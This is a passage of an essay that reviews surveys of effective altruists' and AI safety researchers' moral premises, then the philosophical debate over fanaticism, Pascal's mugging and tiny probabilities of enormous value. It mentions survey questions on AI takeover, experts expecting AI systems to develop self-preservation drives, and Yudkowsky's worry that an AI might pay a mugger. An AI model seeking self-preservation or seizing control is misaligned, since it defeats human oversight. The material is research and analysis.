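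People who agreed with one of the four statements tended to agree with the others (correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.47). They also tended to rate AI risk higher, and global poverty and climate change lower. But agreement was much less related to their ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security, which should also have risen if longtermism made people care more about extinction. Perhaps people rely more on these premises to accept AI risk because the evidence for it is more speculative than the evidence for pandemics. Or perhaps they encountered both ideas through the same friends and blogs.

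About 63% of respondents gave their highest rating to at least one cause that Elsey and Moss classed as longtermist, a group that includes AI risk, biosecurity and nuclear risk. Only 46% agreed with the longtermist statement, so at least roughly one in six respondents gave one of these causes their highest rating without agreeing with it. Elsey and Moss use "longtermist" as a convenient label for causes that people tend to rate similarly, and they warn that people may favour these causes for reasons other than longtermism.

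Support for longtermist causes rises with involvement in effective altruism. Among respondents who described themselves as highly engaged, 47% gave their top rating only to longtermist causes and 13% only to near-term ones such as global poverty. Among the less engaged, 26% gave it only to longtermist causes and 31% only to near-term ones. Moss and Schmiess found the same pattern in an earlier round. Effective altruists who work full-time on AI safety are presumably among the highly engaged, so the 46% figure may understate how many of them are longtermists. It does not cover safety researchers who are not effective altruists.

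Rethink Priorities repeated the questions in 2024, and about 1,850 people rated the causes. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (Rethink Priorities, 2025) reports that AI risk had drawn level with global health and poverty at the top, with 35% of respondents calling AI risk a top priority and 30% saying the same of global health and poverty. Average agreement with longtermism fell by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. Respondents still fell into two camps, and those who agreed with longtermism again rated AI risk higher.

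Respondents also said how they would divide effective altruism's resources among broad groups of causes. On average, they gave about 37% to near-term work for humans, 35% to longtermist causes, and 24% to near-term work for animals. Each group had only a few respondents who wanted to give it everything, as a strict maximizer might.

A commenter named Yarrow asked why anyone would call AI risk a longtermist cause, since people who expect dangerous AI within ten years can worry about it without considering future generations. Scott Alexander had made much the same argument in 2022. Rethink Priorities replied that it had not sorted causes into longtermist and near-term ones this time. It also reported that people who rated AI safety higher gave almost twice as large a share of resources to the longtermist group and less to the near-term groups, and that agreement with the statement about the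 long-term future had a strong positive association with rating AI safety highly.

The allocation finding is weak evidence, because the label on that group read "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)". Someone afraid only for their own children could have put AI there. The link with the philosophical statement is better evidence, because it shows that effective altruists who favour AI safety are more likely to be longtermists than those who don't. But it does not refute Yarrow's point, since a person can believe both that the far future matters most and that the danger to people now alive would be reason enough to favour AI safety.

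### The "lukewarm" dispute

In spring 2024 AE Studio, a company that does alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), surveyed about 250 effective altruists and, separately, about 125 alignment researchers. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related discussion site, and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response. Respondents gave their own views and then predicted what their community believed.

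About 25% of the effective altruists surveyed agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus and about 45% disagreed, though they had predicted that more than 40% would agree. They also rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, but predicted that the community would rate AI risk and other existential risks highest. AE Studio (2024) originally reported in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* that effective altruists had "lukewarm views about longtermism".

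Moss objected that this overstated the result. Rethink Priorities had larger samples, including more than 500 people working at effective altruist organisations and more than 800 doing direct work on a cause, and both groups gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority. AE Studio answered that it had deliberately sampled a narrower population, people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. Moss replied that however he measured involvement, the more involved people still favoured AI risk and biosecurity.

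AE Studio's design may explain part of the gap. AE Studio intended its questionnaire for effective altruists who were not doing technical alignment work, because alignment researchers had a separate survey. Its question about longtermist causes therefore went to a group that, unlike Rethink Priorities' sample, left out many of the people most likely to prioritize AI.

The two organisations' questions also differed, since Rethink Priorities asked how much priority a cause should get and AE Studio asked how "promising" it was. Moss thought "promising" might suggest something new and undeveloped, though he admitted that global health is old and large. He also suspected that people who personally favour longtermist causes might dislike the movement having a primary focus. AE Studio replied that Moss's research had found complaints about too much attention to AI and existential risk. Moss agreed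 that a significant minority felt this way, but thought the community was divided rather than indifferent.

AE Studio later changed its headline to say that effective altruists are "not collectively aligned" about longtermism. Moss's figures better indicate how many effective altruists hold the premise, because his sample was much larger and one of his questions stated the premise directly. Even so, fewer than half of his respondents endorsed it.

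### Misjudging the community's own views

AE Studio found its respondents' wrong predictions about effective altruists' opinions the most surprising part of the project. It noted that the predictions matched the distribution of funding better than the actual distribution of opinion. Someone who sees the largest funder making big grants for AI safety could easily conclude that most effective altruists share that priority.

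But AE Studio asked people to predict the views of the community *as a whole*, then compared their answers with a sample meant to exclude alignment researchers. The predicted figure, somewhat over 40%, is close to the 46% who agreed with a longtermist statement in Rethink Priorities' survey. The wording was different, so the match may be a coincidence, but respondents may have understood the wider community better than AE Studio's comparison suggests.

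Alignment researchers also misjudged some of their colleagues' views. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what humans can, within five years, but they predicted that their colleagues did. They thought other researchers saw safety work and work on making AI more capable as incompatible, when most did not. They underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making real progress on alignment before AGI arrives. But they accurately predicted which lines of research their colleagues found promising, perhaps because that is what alignment researchers mostly talk about.

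Rob Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that the risk from AI is very high. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a permanent and drastic loss of future value, caused by unsolved technical safety problems, above 10%. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger 2021) reports the answers to a similar question he asked in 2021. Of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations, 11 (58%) gave a chance above 10%. Bensinger thought opinions had probably shifted since 2017, but he also wrote that he should have hedged more.

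If researchers do overestimate how widely their colleagues share a premise, some who doubt it may keep quiet because they think they are alone. The premise could then look more settled to newcomers and critics than it is.

### What alignment researchers were not asked

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, by AE Studio, reports the views of about 125 researchers on research directions, when AGI will arrive and whether to pause AI development, which more than 60% favoured. The published results include no question to alignment researchers about longtermism, future generations or consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. AE Studio put its longtermism questions only to effective altruists.

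Alignment researchers and effective altruists both took standard psychological tests, including one that scored their moral attitudes on traditionalism, compassion and liberty. The alignment researchers scored lower on compassion and higher on liberty, but none of the three scales measures whether someone gives moral weight to people who don't exist yet.

Another test had people choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. More than 70% of respondents across the two groups were extremely patient, which AE Studio said makes sense for "rationalist longtermist thinkers". But this is poor evidence of longtermism, because many people will wait a few months for more money without having any opinion about the far future. A test of appetite for risk, on which fewer than 15% of either group scored high, is similarly poor evidence about expected-value reasoning. Someone may hate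 gambling with their own money and still think a charity should maximise expected value.

The sample was also loosely defined. One respondent, who was unsure whether they were an alignment researcher, took part after seeing the link in a chat group for AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers. This respondent found in the public data that roughly 55% of those who had published a paper supported a pause, against roughly 75% of those who had not. AE Studio replied that only 7 of 124 respondents had mentioned the camp and that about 80% had funding for their work. Still, support for longtermism might also vary depending on who counts as a researcher.

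### The leaders' estimates

Surveys of people at the centre of the field ask mainly for probabilities. In February 2026, organisers surveyed attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk, and published the answers of the 59 who consented. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

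These are estimates of baseline risk, and a person can hold them with any moral view. If anything, numbers this high make the long future less necessary to the argument. Suppose only a tenth of the median is extinction, so that the chance everyone dies is 2.5%. On Greaves and MacAskill's guess of a 1% cut per $1 billion, and counting only people now alive, $100 saves:

2.5% × 1% × (100 ÷ 1,000,000,000) × 8 billion = 0.2 lives

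That is eight times the bednet figure, so someone who accepted both numbers could put AI safety first without thinking about future generations.

The answers about spending reveal more about motives. Attendees rated whether the community should direct fewer or more resources to each kind of work, from −2 to +2. Work on scenarios in which a small group uses AI to seize power scored +0.78. "Better futures" work, which tries to improve how good the future is if humanity survives, scored +0.51. Preventing takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals scored −0.14, mainly because people who expected AGI later wanted to spend less on it.

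Support for better futures work is the survey's closest evidence of longtermism. Someone who counted only people now alive might also value this work, since many of them could live to see that future, but it matters far more to someone thinking about the next million years. The question does not allow a firm conclusion, because attendees may have interpreted it differently. A commenter named Jan suspected that some voted for more of everything, while others assumed a fixed budget and so had to give something a negative score.

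Jan's larger complaint was that the organisers had selected people heavily for agreement with the views found around Constellation and Trajan House, research hubs in Berkeley and Oxford with close ties to effective altruism. He guessed that this circle accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers had also recommended that attendees read memos by its prominent members, some of which argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover. He argued that polling the attendees and reporting that leaders agree mostly amplifies views that already get a lot of attention.

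An organiser replied that the group did lean this way, as one would expect at an event about existential risk, but thought Jan overstated the influence of the memos. Attendees had voted on which memos to highlight, and many had probably answered the survey before reading them. Another commenter listed five schools of thought that should be represented at such a meeting, including academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI. An attendee thought that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

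Another commenter, titotal, pointed out that even a better guest list would leave a bias, because people who think AI risk is low or AGI is a long way off rarely become AI safety leaders. The same bias affects any survey about moral premises. If longtermism draws people into the field, a survey of those who stayed will find many longtermists, but it won't show how many people heard the same argument and went to work on something else.

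Bensinger's survey asked about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk how likely it was that "the overall value of the future" would be drastically lower than it could have been, because of too little safety research or because AI systems did not do what their makers intended. Forty-four people replied, with median answers of 20% and 30% respectively. The wording assumes that the value of the whole future is the thing to estimate. A researcher who cared only about people now alive could still have given a number, and readers could not tell this from the results. One respondent complained that the wording covered both a ruined world and a wonderful one that could have been even better.

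Respondents may also be less than fully candid. A commenter on Bensinger's results remembered feeling uneasy about giving honest probabilities in a 2020 survey of alignment and strategy researchers, for fear of making the community look weird, but gave them anyway. An unfashionable opinion about future generations could be just as awkward to admit, particularly to a colleague running the survey.

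### A contrast from outside the movement

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, mostly surveyed people outside effective altruism. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Of the respondents, about two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers had attended the same fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the study.

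Of these experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% thought that people generally overstate such risks. Field found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents saw AI as a tool people can control and switch off, while others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation.

Many respondents did not know the safety literature well. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This idea underlies the power-seeking argument that Thorstad disputes, and people unfamiliar with it have probably not read *The Case for Strong Longtermism* either. Concern was widespread among these respondents, though the question was mild, and that concern is unlikely to come from Bostrom's expected-value calculations.

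None of Field's nine statements mentioned future generations or moral theory. The closest was about whether some AI systems might deserve moral concern for their own sake, and 57% thought so. This omission is informative because Field based the statements on objections that AI experts had raised. He used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 interviews in which another researcher, Vael Gates, had presented the experts with standard arguments for existential risk, and he turned the top nine into statements. They concern questions such as whether AGI is near, whether people could simply turn a system off, and whether safety work wastes time. If many experts had rejected the case for AI safety because they didn't share its view of the distant future, that objection would probably be on the list. It might be missing because Gates's arguments never raised the distant future,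 but then those experts had heard a case for AI safety that didn't need it.

The survey provides very little evidence about safety researchers. All nine averages published for this group are multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from seven respondents. Field also acknowledges that experts already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

### Questions that would settle it

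In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote that discussions of the split between near-term and long-term AI research had not explored why researchers chose different priorities. They suggested that some people may feel a special obligation to those alive today, while others may disagree about how fast AI will advance.

Later work has mostly avoided the question. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on 17 interviews with safety experts about the field's overall strategy, in which the interviewer deliberately avoided the details of philosophical arguments. In July 2026, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, put 14 statements to the public after a panel of 14 people, including Alexander and the philosopher Jeff Sebo, had answered them. The three work on a project called Compassion in Machine Learning (CaML). In *What is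 the Alignment Community Thinking?*, CaML calls the exercise an initial probe and says it would welcome more accurate research on where the field agrees and disagrees.

One poll touched on moral premises by asking whether the next dollar would do more good reducing *s-risks*, the risk of suffering on an enormous scale, than reducing existential risk. One commenter wasn't sure, from a utilitarian point of view, that a surviving civilisation would be better than nothing, but from a humanist one he would rather focus on everybody surviving. Vasco Grilo said that most of the statements were so vague that he could strongly agree or strongly disagree depending on the definitions. Another commenter asked what share of effective altruists working on alignment are negative utilitarians, who prioritise reducing suffering over creating happiness. Tidmarsh replied but gave no figure.

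A useful survey would have to find out what changes people's minds, because agreeing with longtermism and relying on it are different things. Five questions would do most of the work:

- Why did you start working on AI safety, and why do you stay? This should come first and be open-ended, before any mention of future generations can suggest an answer.
- Suppose you learned that an unavoidable natural event will end humanity in 2150, whatever happens with AI. Would you still put AI safety first? Anyone who says yes does not need a future of 10²⁴ people.
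- How low would the chance of an AI catastrophe this century have to be before you moved to other work? Someone who would leave at 1% is treating AI like any other serious hazard. Someone who would stay at one in a billion almost certainly depends on the size of the future.
- How much do you think your own work, or another $1 billion for the field, lowers that chance? Researchers have published many estimates of baseline risk and very few of the difference made.
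- Would you give up saving a thousand people for certain to take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion? This tests expected-value maximization directly, which "low-probability, high-impact" does not.

The sample matters as much as the wording. A good survey would list people who do the work, such as those who write safety papers or serve on safety teams at AI companies and government institutes, and invite a random sample of them. A link posted on the EA Forum mostly reaches that forum's readers. The survey should also record whether respondents consider themselves effective altruists, since a result driven by that group would be little evidence about everyone else. It would also help to include people who left the field, or who considered it and chose something else, because they may have rejected the premises that those who stayed accept.

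## Fanaticism: the debate over tiny probabilities of enormous value

Most people would refuse Greaves and MacAskill's one-in-a-trillion gamble and save the thousand lives for certain. Decision theorists have found it hard to turn that preference into a general rule. Every rule they have tried has other consequences that look about as bad as taking the gamble, and some philosophers now think we should take it.

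### The wager and the mugging

In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that it is in our interest to believe in God, since any chance of eternal happiness outweighs whatever we give up on Earth by believing. A common reply is that there are many possible gods, perhaps including one who admits only atheists to heaven, so the infinite rewards cancel out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging* describes a version of Pascal's wager that needs no infinite rewards. A stranger asks for five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers: 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

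Suppose we set probabilities by a formal version of Occam's razor, which favours hypotheses that a short computer program can describe. The stranger's story then gets a tiny probability. But adding a few symbols to the program makes the number of victims unimaginably larger while lowering the probability only a little, so the expected number of deaths is still enormous, and an expected-value maximizer hands over the five dollars. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay. He worried that an AI system following the rule exactly might pay, whereas a person would laugh the stranger off. He had no satisfactory solution and invited philosophers to look for one.

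*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more than it contains. Pascal refuses every ordinary offer, so the mugger claims magical powers and offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶), and the ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. The expected gain is therefore 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 100 days, minus the one he gives up. Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

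He cannot consistently refuse the deal because he has agreed that doubling the number of happy days always doubles their value, with no upper limit. If the wallet is worth *c* and the chance of payment is *p*, any prize worth more than *c* ÷ *p* makes the deal attractive. Such a prize always exists on an unbounded scale of value, however small *p* is, so the mugger only has to name it.

One reply is that *p* depends on the size of the promise. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that Bostrom's Pascal already reasoned this way. He gave the mugger a 1-in-1,000 chance of returning 100 livres and a much lower chance of returning 20,000, and the mugger did not object. But this protects him only if the probability he assigns keeps falling at least as fast as the promise grows, however large it gets. If he thinks there is some fixed chance above zero that the mugger can deliver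 any amount he promises, some promise will be large enough to persuade him to hand over his wallet.

The economist Robin Hanson, cited in Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* entry, gave a reason why trust might fall that fast. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a huge number of others, so the more lives a stranger claims to control, the less we should believe him. Yudkowsky objects that such a steep penalty would require us to keep disbelieving the stranger even if he tore open the sky in front of us.

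A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked why paying should make the deaths less likely rather than more. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. That is a very slight reason to think paying helps, but it is enough when 3↑↑↑↑3 lives are at stake. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates, and the two consider how far that would protect him from future muggings.

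In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger wants a pint of beer and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action could affect it. He claims no magical powers, so disbelief in magic is no defence against his argument.

### Wilkinson's argument from small steps

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that we should accept fanatical conclusions, which philosophers until recently mostly treated as proof that something had gone wrong. In his example, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into a speculative way of running minds on exotic matter in the distant future. The research will almost certainly fail, and the chance that this donation makes it succeed might be one in 10¹⁰⁰, but success would create infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson shares the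 intuition that the donor should prevent the death, but he doesn't trust it, because people judge small probabilities poorly. Psychologists have found that jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance, and that many patients treat a 1% risk of permanent harm as no risk.

Expected-value maximization obviously implies fanaticism if value is unbounded. Wilkinson wants arguments that would persuade someone who rejects that rule, and the simplest, which he credits to Nick Beckstead, proceeds by small swaps:

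- Start with one life saved for certain.
- Swap it for a 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives. This looks like an excellent trade.
- Swap that for a vastly larger number of lives at 99.9999% of the previous probability. This looks excellent too.
- Keep going. After about 21 million swaps the chance of saving anyone is below one in a billion.

If each swap is an improvement and "better than" is *transitive*, the last gamble is better than saving the life for certain. Transitive means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

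Wilkinson's argument works with any percentage below 100%, as long as a big enough increase in the prize always makes up for cutting the probability to that percentage of its previous value. Someone who would accept 90% needs far fewer swaps to reach a tiny probability. Two hundred are enough, because 0.9²⁰⁰ is about seven in ten billion.

Wilkinson concedes that one could reject one of the swaps. There might be a threshold, perhaps a vague one, below which no prize makes up for any further drop in probability. He says this may seem less strange than fanaticism, so he doesn't base his case on the swaps.

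### What follows from refusing

His next argument is about what we commit ourselves to if we reject fanaticism. Suppose that no prize at a probability of one in a billion is better than saving a thousand lives for certain. If some prize at that probability is still better than saving one life for certain, then multiplying both options in this second choice by a thousand must reverse our preference, even though the probabilities and proportions stay the same. That would make sense for apples, since the thousandth apple is worth less to us than the first, but it makes less sense for lives if the thousandth life saved matters as much as the first.

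Rejecting fanaticism means saying that a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize, however large, is never better than a certain good, even a moment's pleasure. Somewhere between one in a billion and certainty, there must then be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that saving a galaxy at the lower one is no better than a moment's pleasure at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results more absurd than fanaticism.

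He then adapts an old objection from population ethics. A choice between two charities today should not depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, since neither charity can change it. But if we avoid fanaticism by putting a ceiling on value, then the more good lives there were in Egypt, the closer the world already is to the ceiling and the less our choice can add. Which charity we should choose might then depend on how many good lives there were in ancient Egypt.

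Some ways of rejecting fanaticism avoid that result, but under them our uncertainty about ancient Egypt can still affect what we should choose. Suppose we are very unsure how many good lives the world has contained. Saving one more life for certain lifts the total past a given level, say a trillion, only if it would otherwise have fallen exactly one short. A one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous prize could lift it past that level from almost anywhere below. If our uncertainty spreads over more than about a billion lives, and has thick enough tails, the long shot gives the better chance of reaching every possible level. By *stochastic dominance*, a principle that almost all decision theorists accept, one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. The long shot is then the better choice.

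So someone may refuse the long shot when they know what happened in Egypt but have to accept it when they don't. Wilkinson's last case replaces Egypt with the ancient Indus Valley civilisation, about which archaeologists know less. We could spend years finding out exactly how well people lived there. Whatever we discovered, we would then judge the long shot no better than the sure thing. We know this before we start digging, yet until we finish we must choose the long shot.

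Harris, in *Summary*, a plain account of Wilkinson's paper, says that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept at least three unattractive consequences. He also concludes that, in practice, lobbying for nuclear disarmament can be better than handing out medicines, even though the lobbying will very probably achieve nothing. This holds only if the potential benefit is large enough, and it requires a much weaker premise than fanaticism, because a campaign's chance of success is much higher than one in 10¹⁰⁰.

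### Reckless, timid or intransitive

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses the same reasoning but doesn't conclude in favour of fanaticism. In its story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years at 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

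They prove that any theory for ranking uncertain prospects must do one of three things.

- It may be *reckless*, which is nearly the same as fanatical. The person is right to make all 50,000 exchanges.
- It may be *timid*. At some point the person should refuse an exchange, even if the devil offers any finite number of extra years for an arbitrarily small loss of probability.
- It may give up transitivity. Each exchange is an improvement, but the last ticket is not better than the first.

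If a theory is not timid, a large enough prize always compensates for a slight loss of probability. A finite number of these losses can reduce certainty to any probability above zero. By transitivity, the theory then ranks a tiny chance of an enormous prize above a smaller prize that is certain.

Beckstead and Thomas say little about abandoning transitivity because other philosophers have written a great deal about it, but they regard their result as a fair reason to take the option more seriously. The usual objection is that people with intransitive preferences can be exploited. If someone thinks each ticket is better than the one before it, but the first is better than the last, the devil can charge them to return to the first and begin again.

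Timidity has implausible implications in some cases, although it looks sensible at first. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. A second ticket has the same chance of winning, but 99% of wins save 10,000 lives and the other 1% save 999. The second ticket is surely better. A third ticket multiplies the larger prize by ten again and reduces the smaller one to 998. After a thousand such changes, the ticket has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. Every change was an obvious improvement, yet a timid theory can imply that the final ticket is no better than the original, because the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%.

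Timid theories also make distant events matter in the way Wilkinson describes. One option might have a small probability of creating some good lives, while another has a probability a trillion times greater of creating a trillion times as many. Under a timid theory, the second option may not be better if it creates those lives only in cases where some unreachable galaxy is already full of good lives.

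Recklessness has its own problems, and the best known comes from the *St Petersburg gamble*. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is two units of value if the first head comes on the first flip, four on the second, eight on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite. Any prize you win will be finite, so you would want to swap it for a fresh gamble, which means the gamble is better than every one of its possible results. It seems obvious that an option is better than another if it is better than every possible result of the other, but this principle implies that the St Petersburg gamble is better than itself.

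People usually raise this problem as an objection to expected-value reasoning, but Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory has it. Their result assumes transitivity and the weak principle that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

Reckless people also become obsessed with infinity. They prefer a tiny chance of some huge finite prize to any sure thing, so they must also prefer the same chance of an infinite prize. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who are almost certain that infinite value is unattainable, yet use nearly all their resources to look for it instead of building a utopia. In everyday life the practical difference may be small, because a civilisation that survives and flourishes is also in the best position to find infinite value, if there is any. The reasons for everyday choices become strange,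 though. You would give up smoking mainly for the chance of living until someone finds a way to give you infinite value, and avoiding lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

Beckstead and Thomas show that trying to avoid choosing a side by admitting we don't know which theory is right can make things worse. If we weigh moral theories by the same expected-value methods we use for facts, giving any credence at all to a reckless theory makes our overall preferences reckless, because timid theories limit how much value an outcome can have and reckless ones don't. Some philosophers avoid this by acting on whichever theory they find most likely and ignoring the rest.

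### Russell's objection to the arguments for fanaticism

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, found that the general principles behind the arguments about Egypt and distant galaxies also rule out fanaticism, even though the arguments themselves seem to count heavily against rejecting it.

The argument from distant galaxies uses a principle Russell calls *separability*: if one option is better than another, it is still better when we add the same unaffected lives far away to both. Russell applies a proof by other authors to show that separability contradicts stochastic dominance.

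Let W be a St Petersburg gamble that pays in happy lives, so that it yields two lives with probability one half, four with probability one quarter, and so on. Let X and Y be gambles with the same probabilities and one life fewer in every case. W is better than X and better than Y. By separability, a copy of W here and another in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But nothing stops us from linking the gambles with an extra coin. Write N for the number of lives W yields on a given run of flips, and arrange X and Y like this:

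| Lives created | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2N − 1 |
| Y | 2N − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2N | 2N |
| Two copies of W | 2N | 2N |

X and Y have the required probabilities. X, for example, yields one life half the time, three lives a quarter of the time and seven an eighth of the time. But X and Y together always create the same number of lives as two copies of W, so the pair of W gambles cannot be better, and separability leads to a contradiction.

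A fanatic cannot dismiss this by saying that St Petersburg gambles are impossible, since fanaticism is a claim about ever larger prizes at ever smaller probabilities, and a gamble like W combines such prizes. Russell raises a similar objection to the Indus Valley argument, which relies on the idea that we should already choose as we know we would after learning more. Russell argues that fanaticism conflicts with that idea too.

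He says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true. The principles can be restricted so that they no longer cause contradictions, and the restricted versions support fanaticism again if some stronger assumptions are added. He concludes that every consistent view is very strange. His argument still weakens Wilkinson's case, because if everyone has to limit the principle that distant lives don't matter, having to limit it is not by itself an objection to rejecting fanaticism. The swap argument survives, because it needs only transitivity and the willingness to keep swapping.

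Wilkinson has since defended the premises of the Egypt argument against Russell's objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2025), Christian Tarsney suggests a compromise. He argues that we cannot consistently refuse every fanatical gamble, given some modest assumptions, including that any outcome could be better or worse than it is. But the argument for accepting all of them needs more contentious premises. He suggests that a reasonable person may have no settled preference between some long shots and some sure things. This view is easier to accept than either extreme, but it does not help a donor decide where to give.

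### Putting a ceiling on value

The most direct way to avoid paying the mugger is to hold that value has an upper limit. If no amount of happy life could be worth more to Pascal than a million happy days, then a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of any amount is worth at most a ten-billionth of a happy day to him, so he should keep his wallet.

The value of some goods plausibly has a ceiling. Perhaps the ten-billionth year of one person's life would add little to that life's value, though Beckstead and Thomas doubt even that. They find a ceiling much less plausible for the number of people saved, and less plausible still for suffering, since extra years of misery don't seem to become less bad.

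The ceiling also distorts choices that involve no small probabilities at all. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would bring someone very close to the limit, and offer that person two bets on a coin:

- heads, 10¹⁰ happy years; tails, an hour of misery
- heads, 10⁸⁰ happy years; tails, an hour and one second of misery

Someone near the ceiling gains almost nothing from the extra years, so the additional second of misery can outweigh them, and they should take the first bet.

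A ceiling on value doesn't stop people from favoring long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are nearly sure that the past was as good as the present, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. If the official history is right, the world is already near the ceiling and any improvement counts for almost nothing. An altruist there might pass over a policy that would almost certainly benefit everybody alive and choose one that would help a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

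### Ignoring small probabilities

Another response is to treat very unlikely outcomes as if they could not happen. The idea goes back at least to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli. The Comte de Buffon, a French naturalist, put the threshold at one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man will die within the day, a risk he does not normally worry about. The philosopher Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), prefers one in two quadrillion. These thresholds differ by a factor of 200 billion, so two people who accept the same principle could disagree about nearly every important case.

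Monton argues that maximizing expected value is a good policy only for someone who can repeat a bet many times. We live once and briefly, so we will never see the one win in a quadrillion that makes up for the losses. Wilkinson finds this reasonable for choices about one's own life, but replies that many people make moral decisions, and if all of them take good long shots, some of the bets will succeed. I think this reply works for bets that many people can make separately. It is weaker for a unique bet, or for many bets that all depend on a single fact, such as whether the mugger's magic is real.

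Nicholas Smith argues that we may ignore small chances because nobody can calculate with unlimited precision, so a usable theory must allow some margin of error, including around zero. Wilkinson answers that if we may ignore chances below some small number, the same tolerance should let us ignore chances just below twice that number, then three times, and so on up to certainty. Smith's preferred version also avoids a fixed threshold. When a gamble has finitely many outcomes, it allows the threshold to be lower than the probability of the least likely one, so it does not rule out fanaticism.

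The problem most philosophers notice first is how to divide up outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years seems far above any threshold for ignoring an outcome. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each extremely improbable. If we count each way as a separate outcome, we ignore all of them and conclude that the chance is worth nothing. A similar problem arises if we pick a number at random between zero and one and award that many years, because every exact number has a probability of zero.

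Beckstead and Thomas offer a repair called *tail discounting*, which applies the threshold to the extreme ends of the range rather than to individual outcomes. We ignore outcomes so extreme that the chance of doing at least that well (or at least that badly) is below the threshold, except to break ties. This removes the problem of division, since it no longer matters how finely we describe the years.

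But tail discounting still gives implausible results near the threshold. It can imply that a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is no better than a chance of creating one life, even when the second chance is only a few trillionths of a per cent higher. It also still favours many long shots. With a threshold of one in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a big enough prize is better than any certain good.

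Petra Kosonen, in *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps*, argues that people who ignore small probabilities can be exploited through a *money pump*, a series of trades that they are happy to pay for one by one but that leaves them worse off than if they had done nothing. Suppose Ann ignores all chances below 1%. She has a ticket that becomes valid only if a gate opens, and the gate has a 25% chance of opening. A valid ticket has a 2% chance of paying $100,000. Her overall chance of winning is 0.5%, so she treats the ticket as worthless and gladly pays a dollar to swap it for one that pays $100 if the gate opens.

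If the gate stays shut, both tickets are worthless and she has lost a dollar. If it opens, her old ticket now has a 2% chance of winning. That is above her threshold and worth $2,000 on average, so she pays another dollar to get it back. In either case she ends up where she would have been without trading, minus the fees.

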